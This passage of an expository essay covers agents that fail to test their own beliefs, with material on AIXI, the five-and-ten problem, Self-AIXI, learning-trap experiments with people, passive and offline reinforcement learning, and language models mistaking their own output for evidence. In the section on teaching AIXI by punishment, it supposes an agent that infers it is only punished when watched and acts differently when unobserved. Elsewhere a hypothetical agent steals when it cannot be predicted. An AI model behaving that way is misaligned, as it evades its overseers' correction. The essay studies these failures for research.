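But this argument makes every sudden change improbable, including the pleasant ones that might lead AIXI to drop the anvil. Suppose AIXI earns ½ per period, and the program that predicts life as usual is 15 bits shorter than one in which dropping the anvil brings a reward of 1 per period forever, and 20 bits shorter than one in which it brings endless blanks and no reward. AIXI then assigns the
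first of these changes 32 times the probability of the second. It would gain ½ per period from the first and lose ½ from the second, so it drops the anvil. If the two program lengths were swapped, it would leave the anvil alone. Yudkowsky's "at some point" is therefore too strong, especially since AIXI can stop exploring altogether, although nothing in its design makes it careful.

### Teaching it to be careful

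Its makers could try to teach it by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifted an anvil, or by holding a magnet to one of its fuses and letting it see that its right arm slowed down. After enough small injuries, a good predictor should expect large ones to be worse.

Rob B sees three difficulties with punishment. First, AIXI would learn what its makers think is deadly, so it would ignore any danger it expected them to overlook. Second, small punishments don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and a good Bayesian might jump to find out. Preventing this would take a threatened punishment about as large as all the reward AIXI could still hope for. Third, AIXI would notice that a hand moved towards the punishment button each time it was punished. It would suspect that cliffs were harmless when nobody was watching, and the first time it went near an edge alone, it would find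 no punishment.

The defender then suggests putting AIXI through a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body breaks. This fear would work like Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior and have the same drawback. A fear strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing it may also stop AIXI from doing harmless things, but if the fear is weaker, AIXI may test it and find it false.

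The magnet is more promising because the agent learns something true about its hardware. How much it learns depends on whether it can connect a slow arm with corrupted choices, which AIXI in its original form cannot do.

### Tests that destroy the tester

An agent that understands it can die still has trouble learning what would kill it. Suppose the trader thinks it equally likely that the voyage to Africa is harmless or that it kills half of those who make it. She is certain to survive if the voyage is harmless and has a ½ chance if it is not, so each voyage she survives doubles the odds that it is harmless. After five voyages the odds are 32:1, and she is 97 per cent sure that the voyage is harmless.

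Suppose the voyage does kill half of those who make it. If a thousand traders like her set out, about 31 are alive after five voyages, and all of them are 97 per cent sure that the voyage is harmless. Each has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the evidence against their belief reached only the roughly 969 traders who died.

The rule that the expected posterior equals the prior still holds. Before the first voyage, the trader gives herself a 25 per cent chance of dying. If she survives, her credence that the voyage is harmless will be two thirds, and if she dies, it should be zero:

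0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

The average should include the zero, but nobody ever holds that belief, so as long as she lives, her own voyages can only make her more confident.

The trap that the trader feared earlier, in which pirates took everything she owned, would at least have shown her that she had been wrong. Ruin and death may have the same effect on her future income, but after ruin she can still revise her beliefs and warn others.

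Some tests destroy only the agent's memory of the result. Suppose a robot wonders whether a strong magnet would erase the last day from its memory, and tries one in the evening. If the magnet does erase it, the robot wakes up with no memory of the test and wonders the same thing again. It may repeat the experiment every evening for years. Rob B raises this difficulty for any plan to teach AIXI about its memory by letting AIXI tamper with that memory. The robot could solve the problem by recording the test in a notebook that the magnet can't affect, provided that it later trusted what it had written.

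The safest evidence about a deadly danger comes from what happens to other people. If half of the merchants who sail to Africa die, the trader can learn this without sailing. Her estimate of her own risk then depends on how similar to them she thinks she is. If she is 90 per cent sure that she is like them, and thinks she is otherwise immune, she puts her own chance of dying at 45 per cent. If she is 99 per cent sure that she is immune, she puts it at 0.5 per cent. If her self-model is wrong about this, she may sail and die even though her world-model is accurate about other merchants.

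AIXI is like a person who is certain of being an exception to what happens to others. Rob B argues that people can watch others die and draw conclusions about minds like their own, whereas AIXI has no class of minds to which it belongs. One of his readers suggested that two identical agents with cameras and mirrors might recognise each other. Another replied that the survivor would treat its twin's destruction as just another observation. A stronger version of the suggestion also lets several computable versions of AIXI read each other's inputs. If an anvil turned one agent's inputs to garbage, the others might infer that they worked the same way and avoid anvils. The reader who proposed this version called it plausible but did not prove it.

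### Five dollars or ten

An agent can also hold false beliefs about an action because the agent never takes that action. The program that took a $5 bill instead of a $10 one had complete information about its surroundings, unlike the trader at home, who lacked evidence about Africa. Researchers call the program's situation the five-and-ten problem.

*Embedded Agency* gives the details. The program knows its own code and the rules of the game, which are that it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

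"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y."

The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof that taking the $5 gets it x and taking the $10 gets it y, where x is greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof, which is unexpected because the design seems sensible. It proves a statement P: if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.

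The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of logic can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P. A system can therefore prove that "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway.

For the two bills, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof.
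2. P promises $5 for one bill and nothing for the other, so the program takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10, and anything follows from a false premise, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program can work this out too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
6. It finds the proof and takes the $5.

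The first step only supposes that P is provable, but Löb's theorem then shows that it is. P is true only because the program never takes the $10, so the program is mistaken to use P to decide whether to take it.

The result partly depends on the program's default choice. A program that looked for the shortest proofs first, and then took whichever bill they showed to be better, would take the $10, since it is very easy to prove what each bill is worth. But if the game is harder to predict, the misleading proof may again be the shortest one.

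### Conditioning on what never happens

A Bayesian agent faces the same problem in another form. To find the expected utility of taking the $10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that action:

P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, both numbers on the right are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. An ideal Bayesian that knows its own code can't avoid this, because it already knows everything that follows from the code, including its choice. It could then believe anything about what would happen if it took the $10 without contradicting the rest of its beliefs.

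A little doubt makes the fraction defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a cosmic ray will damage its circuits and make it take the $10. With damaged circuits, it would probably drop the money, so it expects to keep only $1 on average. That forecast may be accurate for such an accident, but the agent shouldn't use it to decide what to do while its circuits are working.

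Now suppose a random device inside the agent makes it take the $10 in 1 per cent of rounds. Once it has seen what those rounds bring, its expectations change:

| When it takes the $10 | Probability in each round | What it expects from the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | Undefined |
| Only after damage | 0.0001% | $1 |
| After damage or at random | About 1% | $9.999 |

The agent then starts taking the $10 by choice. It may have to wait, since the device has a 37 per cent chance of doing nothing in the first 100 rounds, but its chance of doing nothing in the first 500 is below 1 per cent.

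The agent must actually take the $10, not just think that it might. A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) suggested that an infinitely small probability of taking the $10 would be enough. Garrabrant answered that this worked only because it included some real exploration, and that an agent that never took the $10 would have no justification for its uncertainty.

The agent must also be unable to tell in advance when the device will act. Otherwise it can believe that the $10 bill is worth $10 in random rounds and nothing in the rest. That hypothesis gives every round the agent has seen the same probability as the truth does, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A program that reasons by proofs can make itself unpredictable by taking whichever bill it has proved it will not take. It then can't correctly prove that it will take the $5 bill, and Garrabrant expects it to prove,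 given enough time, what each bill is really worth.

Even genuine experiments can mislead an agent when other people can predict its behavior. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that applies for work as a security guard. If it steals once, at random, nobody foresees the theft and it keeps the goods, so stealing seems worthwhile. But an interviewer who could read its code would never hire it if stealing were its policy.

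People seem to manage with strange beliefs about actions they don't take. If you ask a man who knows that he always takes the $10 what would happen if he took the $5, he may answer that he would have to be blind. Demski explains in the same discussion that this belief does him no harm, because he takes the $10 anyway. A formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about taking the $10.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

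The program's belief about the $10 is true because the program holds it. The trader may have beliefs of this kind about herself. Suppose she keeps her nerve in a storm 90 per cent of the time if she thinks her chance of keeping it is above 50 per cent, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If she starts with an estimate of 60 per cent, she will do better than she expected, and her estimate will probably rise to 90 per cent. If she starts at 30 per cent, she will do worse, and her estimate will probably fall to 10 per cent.

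Both estimates become accurate, so neither future trader will find an error in her forecasts. The usual defence of Bayesian updating doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the facts don't depend on what the agent believes about them. The timid trader is right that she will probably lose her nerve, but she may be wrong about why. If she thinks she is timid by nature and would panic however confident she felt, her panic in each storm will fit that explanation as well as the true one, which is that she panics because she lacks confidence.

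To test this belief, she would have to face a storm while feeling confident. She can choose to sail but not to believe that she will be brave, so no ordinary action gives her the evidence. A friend's flattery might accidentally make the test possible by convincing her that she will be brave.

Beliefs can also make themselves false. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a mapmaker tries to draw the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at his map and build the road somewhere else, so whatever he draws is wrong. Using probabilities may avoid this problem. Suppose confidence makes the trader careless, so that if she puts her chance of a safe voyage at c, it is really 1 − c. An estimate of 80 per cent leads to so many accidents that she lowers it, and one of 20 per cent leads to so few that she raises it. Only an estimate of 50 per cent is correct, and she moves towards it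 with experience. Unlike a self-fulfilling belief, a belief that undermines itself keeps producing evidence against itself.

Others can take advantage of this. *Embedded Agency* considers a predictor that tells an agent what the agent will do. If the trader sails when told she will sail and stays home when told she will stay, either prediction will come true, so the predictor can control her by choosing which one to make.

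### Putting the agent in its own model

Several researchers have tried to give AIXI a self-model. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which has a second set of hypotheses about what its own policy is. It updates these on its actions, and values an action a by assuming that afterwards it will behave as it predicts:

value of a = Σ ω(π) × w(ν) × Q(a, π, ν), summed over all policies π and environments ν

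ω(π) is the agent's credence that π is its own policy, w(ν) is its credence in the environment ν, and Q is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in ν and then following π.

If Self-AIXI's true policy is among its hypotheses, its predictions about its own behaviour become accurate, on average, along the history it actually produces. It needs no deliberate test for this, because it always observes its own actions. A second theorem says that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, judged by its own beliefs about the environment. It would then share AIXI's reluctance to explore. This theorem also requires the agent to be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that no single unusual action may lead to a situation where the agent falls much further short of the best possible policy than it normally does. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition but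 do not prove it.

Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion, and gives an example in which it can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another one. It swims very well, but it isn't sure that it would choose to swim once in the water. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that it would swim, it values jumping in at 0.3 and stays where it is. In fact it would certainly swim, because that would be the only sensible choice in the water, but it never jumps in and so never finds this out.

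AIXI would plan the jump and the swim together and set off. It can do this because it assumes it will later act as planned, which is also why it keeps returning to the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that designers can't avoid some trade-off between these two errors.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, whereas joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, uses one universal prior to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. This makes learning harder in one respect, because no hypothesis in that prior can compute the agent's own choices. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns even an environment that repeats each action back to it. In their proof, an imaginary adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. Rescaling joint AIXI's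 predictions so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but nobody knows whether the same is true for environments that involve chance.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to embedded Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are about the whole universe, including both the agent and its surroundings. These agents learn from their own actions as well as from what follows. So if the trader has a sister who thinks as she does, her own decision to sail is evidence that her sister will too.

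The "grain of uncertainty" condition requires the agent to give every possible finite history a probability above zero, so that it never has to divide zero by zero. The "grain of truth" condition requires the agent's prior to give the true universe a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations then converge to the truth with probability 1. The grain of truth is hard to arrange because the true universe contains the agent, and changing the agent's prior may change how it acts and so which universe is true. The researchers solve this with a new kind of universal predictor and with reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that can answer questions about programs that consult those same oracles.

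Their theorem covers only the history that actually happens, so it does not help the agent that takes the $5. In an invented example, that agent starts with equal credence in two universes. In A, it always takes the $5. In B, it chooses at random, and the $10 bill almost always turns out to be worthless. The agent takes the $10 only in B, so it expects the bill to be worth almost nothing and takes the $5. Each time it does, the odds of A to B double. After ten rounds they are 1,024:1, and the agent's predictions about itself are nearly perfect. But because it never takes the $10 in A, its estimate of the bill's value still comes entirely from B, which it has almost completely rejected.

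Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, also predicts actions and observations together and uses a reflective oracle. It plans one step at a time without assuming that it will control its later actions, so it can learn that radiation makes it drop barrels. Its estimates of each action's value become correct if hardware faults always give every action some fixed chance of happening. Wyeth admits that this is "smuggling in a free exploration rate", since the faults make the agent take actions it would not choose.

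He also tried to prove, without relying on such faults, that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is almost sure both of how a deterministic environment works and of how it will itself behave. He has since marked the theorem as broken because he had overlooked that the agent may underestimate the actions it doesn't take.

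## Experiments on people and machines that stop testing or never act

The trader, the monopolist and AIXI are theoretical agents. People and trained networks do not calculate discounted values at each step, so only experiments can show whether they get stuck as the theory predicts. Some experiments have studied learners that stop testing after a bad result, and others have studied learners that never act and see only the results of someone else's actions.

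### One dull lecture

In 2001 Jerker Denrell and James March, who studied how organisations learn, used a simulation to show that returning to whatever has gone well and avoiding whatever has gone badly can make false beliefs last. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

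Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, illustrate the effect with a weekly lecture series that is usually good. A newcomer happens to hear a dull talk and doesn't come back, so she goes on believing that the series is dull. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because someone who hears the one brilliant talk in a dull series will return and soon learn that most of its talks are dull.

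As an invented example, suppose the newcomer keeps attending until dull talks outnumber good ones. If 80 per cent of the talks are good, the chance that she ever gives up is 25 per cent, by the same kind of calculation as for the trader who abandoned a good market. If only 20 per cent are good, or exactly half, she is certain to give up eventually. When half are good, and a good talk gains her as much as a dull one loses her, attending is worth the same on average as an evening at home, yet everyone ends up at home. An observer might mistake this response to experience for a dislike of risk.

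Denrell and March's result comes from a model, and people may not behave as it predicts. Rich and Gureckis report that the effect is surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory when people face a single uncertain option. One reason may be that people often give up rewards for information. A learner who considers how useful a result would be later will give up on an option less easily, although Rothschild's seller considered this and could still abandon the better price.

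### Beans and bees

Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook (2004) found a clearer effect when people had to learn about many things at once. In their computer game, players came across beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Some beans added points and others took points away, and players learned a bean's value only by eating it.

Players learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones. A player who wrongly thought a bean was good would eat it and discover the mistake, but one who wrongly thought a bean was bad would avoid it, so the belief persisted. When the experimenters also revealed the value of the beans players refused, the difference in learning disappeared, which suggests that the missing feedback had caused it.

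A dislike can also spread from things a person has tried to things she has not. In Rich and Gureckis's 2015 experiment, 101 people recruited online played beekeepers. The bees differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Bees with one combination of two of these features, such as two legs and spots, were dangerous, and the rest were friendly. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

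Suppose a player has been stung by two-legged bees and stops paying attention to their pattern. Half of the two-legged bees are friendly, but harvesting from all of them would lose her an average of 4 cents per hive, so as long as she ignores the pattern, she is right to avoid them. Over sixteen hives, one of each variety, she earns 16 cents instead of the 24 she could have earned by looking at both features. All the bees she approaches are friendly, as her rule predicts, and she never meets the friendly two-legged ones.

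One group of players learned what was in a hive only if they harvested from it, while the other group also learned what was in the hives they avoided. After 64 hives, both groups took a test without feedback. Players with full feedback chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, and those with partial feedback 71.5 per cent. The choices of players with partial feedback matched a one-feature rule on 83 per cent of trials, compared with 74 per cent for those with full feedback. Players with partial feedback guessed on average that 36 per cent of the hives were dangerous, while those with full feedback guessed 28 per cent. The true figure was 25 per cent.

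This first study gives the idea only moderate support. The difference between the guesses could have been due to chance, and the groups earned about the same on average, partly because a few fully informed players harvested from almost every hive and were often stung. In the first sixteen trials, the players with partial feedback also approached more hives than the fully informed players, apparently to learn about them.

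Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a program that learns categories and can shift its attention between features. The program got stuck when it received feedback only on the hives it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on hives chosen at random. It got stuck because it lacked information about the bees its rule told it to avoid. A version that could not shift its attention also came close to the best score, though it learned more slowly. With full feedback, however, being able to focus on a few features improved the program's performance.

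Rich and Gureckis (2018) called such a stable false belief a "learning trap" in *The limits of learning*. In this later series of experiments, people fell into the trap reliably, even after changes to the task that should have helped them. Only about a fifth of participants learned the two-feature rule. Nearly half settled on a single feature and were typically convinced they had mastered the task.

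Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, tested whether early luck decides who gets trapped. They gave 456 people a similar game with eight kinds of bee and varied the order of the first 24 encounters. In one order, players met a dangerous bee before they had seen every safe combination, so a single feature seemed to explain the danger. In another, they saw all the safe combinations first. After 96 trials, their choices in a final test were as follows:

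| Players learned about | Order of the first bees | Used both features | Used one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bee | Random | 72% | 5% |
| Every bee | One feature seems decisive | 72% | 8% |
| Every bee | All safe combinations first | 84% | 4% |
| Only bees they approached | Random | 48% | 21% |
| Only bees they approached | One feature seems decisive | 40% | 43% |
| Only bees they approached | All safe combinations first | 54% | 29% |

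The remaining players followed neither rule consistently. With partial feedback, the misleading order doubled the share of trapped players compared with a random order. With full feedback, it made little difference because players saw the friendly bees that contradicted the simple rule even when they didn't approach them. The order meant to protect players from the trap worked no better than the random order. The trap was common in this game, but many players with partial feedback still found the correct rule.

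Players trapped by a simple rule lose more when the world changes. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had settled on such a rule often failed to notice that different features had begun to predict the rewards. Children may be less prone to this trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* reports three studies in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the environment better, though exploring can mean giving up rewards.

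In other experiments with the bee game, many trapped players switched to the correct rule after seeing another learner's choices, even when that learner was following a different wrong rule. Seeing the other learner approach a two-legged bee gives the trapped player some reason to think the bee may be safe, without her having to risk a sting.

Like the trader at home, the trapped beekeeper receives no evidence against her belief. But the trader gave the truth some credence and had reason to think a test too expensive, while the beekeeper has stopped considering the truth because none of the rules she has in mind combines two features. Even if she approached a friendly two-legged bee, she might attribute its friendliness to luck.

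### The kitten that did not walk

The beekeepers could choose which hives to approach. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment in which half the animals had no control over what they saw. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a carousel for about three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked around. The other sat in a small basket at the opposite end of a pivoting bar, which carried it along as the first one moved, so both saw much the same striped walls.

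The kittens that had walked learned to guide their movements by sight. For example, they put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens did neither at first, but they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

The carried kitten had seen as much as its partner, but its leg movements did not affect what it saw. It therefore had no data on how the view changes when it takes a step. In the terms used for the trader, it lacked evidence linking its self-model to its world-model, and seeing more while being carried would not have provided it.

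Ten pairs is a small sample, and the two kittens in each pair differed in more than their control over the carousel. Richard Walk and colleagues later argued that attention could explain the result, since a kitten has little reason to watch scenery it can't influence. If so, the carried kitten might have learned by watching if something had held its interest.

### A network that watches another play

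Artificial networks allow a better-controlled comparison, because a researcher can train both learners on exactly the same data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the paired design with networks that learn to play 57 Atari games. Such a network takes the screen image as input and estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each possible move. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally makes a random one.

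The two networks in each pair had the same structure but different random starting values. Only the active network's moves produced training data. The passive network trained on the same data in the same order, and it played only when the researchers tested its skill. Unlike the carried kitten, it had a record of every move as well as every result. It still generally failed to learn to play well from data that had been enough for its partner. After 100 million steps of play, the two networks rated different moves highest in more than three quarters of the situations that came up.

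Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to gaps in the data. An active network mostly makes the move it rates highest, so the record contains few examples of other moves. The passive network estimates the value of those moves from what it has learned about similar ones, and some of its estimates are too high. An active network with the same fault would soon try the overrated move, do badly and lower its estimate. The passive network can't do this because the record contains only its partner's choices.

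Small errors of this kind can ruin a game, because a player who picks the move with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimated moves. In an invented example, the best move in each situation has four alternatives, and the network has a 10 per cent chance of rating each alternative above the best move. If the errors are independent, the network has a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of choosing wrongly in any one situation, and only a 1.5 per cent chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. A wrong move may also lead to a part of the game that the network's partner seldom visited, where the network's estimates are even worse.

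In the bean game, players who overrated a bean soon corrected themselves by eating it. The passive network's false likings last because it doesn't act on them. A learner that never acts can keep overrating things as well as underrating them.

Networks of this kind learn partly from their own estimates of what will happen next, so a wrong estimate could reinforce itself. This made the passive network's errors larger but was not their main cause. When the researchers had the passive network learn from the active network's estimates of the future instead of its own, its values were no higher than the active network's, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games.

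A second experiment began with a network that already played well. The researchers made two identical copies of it. They stopped the first from learning but let it keep playing, and trained the second on that play, so the second learned from the same behaviour it had started with. The second copy's play rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games.

The researchers found the cause in a related test, where they trained a copy only to estimate how well the fixed policy would do. Its estimates were accurate for the moves in the data but not for unusual moves, and when it used these estimates to choose moves, it played as badly as before. The guarantee for a Bayesian agent's on-policy beliefs likewise doesn't extend to actions the agent doesn't take.

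But the network does worse than a Bayesian agent would. If the trader starts with a correct opinion about Africa, another season at home doesn't change it. The network uses the same adjustable numbers to evaluate every move, so training that changes them to fit common moves also changes its estimates for rare ones. This can make a correct estimate wrong without any evidence against it.

Other changes to the experiment support this explanation:

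- When the active network made more random moves, the passive one did better relative to its partner, because the record contained more alternatives.
- When the game itself sometimes ignored a move and repeated the previous one, the passive network gained almost nothing. This made the results more random without adding new choices to the record.
- More training on the same data made the passive network worse.
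- If 10 to 20 per cent of the data came from its own play, the gap between the networks shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it vanished.

The last result is the most direct evidence that a learner needs to try out its own choices, but it does not show that every fixed record is inadequate. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had earlier trained networks successfully on a record of 200 million steps, whereas the passive network normally drew on only the latest million. Ostrovski and colleagues found that storing more steps helped somewhat, though it mostly seemed to delay the failure. They studied most of their variations on only four games, and they conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data.

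### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed record. It matters in medicine and robotics, where records already exist and experiments can be expensive or dangerous. Most methods are designed to keep the learner from relying on its guesses about actions that aren't in the record.

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. Implicit Q-learning, from 2021, avoids evaluating those actions at all during training. Other methods keep the learner's policy close to the one that produced the data, or use a learned model of the environment to fill the gaps. A larger and more varied record also helps because it leaves fewer gaps.

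Pessimism about untried actions protects a learner from a disastrous choice, but the learner still doesn't know what those actions are worth. Suppose a hospital's records show that one treatment works 50 per cent of the time, and contain no case of another that would work 80 per cent. A learner that overrates untried treatments, as the passive network overrated untried actions, might recommend a harmful one. A pessimistic learner will recommend the familiar treatment and, like the trader, never discover the better one.

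Many later methods therefore use the record only as a starting point. In 2023, Philip Ball and colleagues trained agents on batches drawn half from an old record and half from the agent's own new experience, the same mixture that had closed the gap between the paired networks. An agent that can safely collect even a little experience of its own can test a guess instead of trusting it or assuming the worst.

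### Text that other people wrote

A language model begins its training much like the passive network, by learning to predict the next word in text that others, mostly people, have written. This gives it much more evidence than the trader had at home. The text includes reports from people who sailed, ran experiments, changed their minds and described what had gone wrong. A model can learn from this testimony what followed from actions it never took, just as the trader could learn about Africa from honest captains.

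This evidence also tests the model's predictions, because each word can match or differ from what the model predicted. But people wrote those words, so they don't show what would follow if the model wrote the next sentence itself and made a mistake.

Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of careful drivers, and each second it has a 1 per cent chance of drifting out of its lane. Over 100 seconds, it has a 63 per cent chance of drifting out at least once. Careful drivers seldom leave their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The program may therefore predict the drivers almost perfectly but be unable to recover from its own first error.

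Published proofs contain few uncorrected slips, so a model that learns from them gets plenty of evidence about correct proofs but much less about how to recognise the slips it tends to make. Text written before the model existed can only describe people and older models, whose weaknesses may be different.

A method called DAgger addresses this problem in imitation learning. The learner acts, and an expert then gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, including those it reached through its own errors. A language model can get similar evidence by running a program it wrote and seeing an error message, or from a user who tells it that its answer was wrong. The lack of tests is therefore a limitation of training on other people's text, and it need not apply to a model that also acts and sees the results.

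### Mistaking one's own output for evidence

When a language model goes from only reading text to producing it, it can make a new mistake by treating its own words as though someone better informed had written them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imagined example. A customer asks a fast-food program what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer says no, it's tacos, and the program agrees. When asked again, it goes back to cheeseburgers.

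They explain the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A program has learned by watching an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. Before the expert chooses, the program gives each box a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize. If the expert opens the first box, the program can correctly infer that the prize is there.

Now the program has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking one at random, say the first. If it applies the same inference to its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in the first box. If it had picked the second box, it would have become equally certain about that one. The expert's choice was evidence because the expert's knowledge of the prize's location caused it, but the program chose without that knowledge.

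In terms of odds, an expert's choice of the first box has a probability of 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not. The program's random choice has a probability of ½ either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Ortega and colleagues write the correct belief with Pearl's do-operator:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

The Bayesian agent in Leike's thesis avoided this error automatically, because its own choices cancelled out of Bayes' rule. A model that learns to predict whole conversations, including the actions in them, can make the same error unless it marks which words are its own.

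The error can also persist despite contrary evidence. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot-machine levers pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program that imitates the expert starts by giving each lever a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

Suppose the program pulls the third lever and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if the third lever is the best as it is if another lever is, so the program's credence that the third lever is best should fall from 20 to about 8 per cent. But if the program also counts its own pull as an expert's, it multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2:1 in favour of the third lever, and the program's credence rises to 33 per cent despite the loss.

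If the first lever is really the best, each pull of the third multiplies the odds of the third against the first by a geometric average of about 3.5, even though the third pays only a quarter of the time. The higher odds make the program more likely to pull the third lever again and produce more of the same false evidence.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each of two ways of updating. When the program counted its own pulls as evidence, it got stuck on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it was pulling the best lever at least four times out of five by the end of every run. These six short runs illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs in real language models.

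The error does little damage when the user's words make the situation clear, because they outweigh the false evidence and the two ways of updating give nearly the same answer. It does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous and the model cannot get more.

### When output returns as training data

The same mistake can build up more slowly if a model's text ends up on the web and a later model trains on it. Ortega and colleagues warn that relearning from such text only confirms the model's biases. Suppose 100 people have written about a question and 60 of them answer yes. A model trained on this text answers yes 60 per cent of the time, and 10,000 of its answers end up on the web.

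The overall share of yes answers is still 60 per cent, but it now appears to rest on 10,100 texts. If 100 better-informed people write new texts and only 20 of them say yes, the share falls to 40 per cent among human texts but only to 59.6 per cent among all texts, including the model's. If the model had always published its most probable answer, the overall share would have reached 99.6 per cent before the new people wrote. A reader who knew which texts came from the model could leave them out of the count, as a trader should with sailors who repeat one another's stories.

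### Teaching a model to tell its actions from its observations

Ortega and colleagues propose to prevent the error during training. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, which may be a bad one. The expert then reveals what he would have done at that point. The training procedure penalises the model for giving the expert's action too low a probability, but does not teach it to treat its own action as the expert's. After enough training, the model imitates the expert without learning from its own choices.

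This requires an expert who can respond to the model's actions. If the model has only recordings of the expert, learning a policy that adapts correctly becomes much harder, because the recordings don't show what the expert knew when he acted. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, applies the rule about actions to a universal prior like Solomonoff's. Each hypothesis is a program that can generate a whole interaction, including what the agent does. The agent updates only on the world's responses:

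new weight of a program ∝ old weight × probability it gave to the response, given the action

If two programs agree about how the world responds and differ only in the actions they prescribe, the agent's own actions never change their odds. The agent acts by drawing a program at random, in proportion to the current weights, and doing what that program would do.

This leaves the agent with no evidence about which of the two programs to imitate. Ortega's solution is to let a coin toss decide, at certain points, whether the world or the agent supplies the next piece of text. When the world supplies it, the agent sees the answer. A teacher who sometimes completes an exercise and sometimes asks the pupil to do it would have roughly the same effect. The pupil learns from the exercises the teacher completes, and has to use the same method for the rest because she can't tell beforehand which ones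 she will have to do.

Under these conditions Ortega proves a limit on the agent's mistakes. If there is always one right continuation, the agent has prior weight w on the program for the world, and the chance that the agent has to write is ρ, then

expected number of mistakes ≤ ρ/(1−ρ) × ln(1/w)

For a program of 100 bits, w is 2^(−100), and the limit with a fair coin is 69 mistakes, even over an endless sequence. The limit rises to about 624 if the agent has to write nine times out of ten. AIXI could not have a comparable guarantee, because nobody showed it what a better action would have been.

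The guarantee therefore depends on the coin toss, not on the agent looking for tests. Ortega describes two ways the guarantee can fail. A teacher might show the answers only to easy exercises and never correct the pupil on the hard ones. Or the pupil might know in advance when she must answer alone. She could then hold a false belief about just those cases, and every answer the teacher showed her would fit it.

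Ortega also considers hypotheses that agree about everything the agent has seen so far. He writes that the agent can separate them only by choosing actions whose results they predict differently. This is a little too strong for his own setting, where answers supplied by the world also count as evidence, but it is correct if no such answers arrive. He adds that his results show that the agent will come to act as the world would have acted in its place, which may be good or bad. They don't show that it will earn much reward or be safe.

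### Whether language-model agents look for contrary evidence

An agent that correctly separates its actions from its observations may still choose uninformative actions. Ortega treats a language model's use of a tool as an action and the tool's output as an observation, so a model with tools can test its beliefs. Researchers have begun to study whether such models do. The studies below are from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results show how these agents can fail but not how often current ones do.

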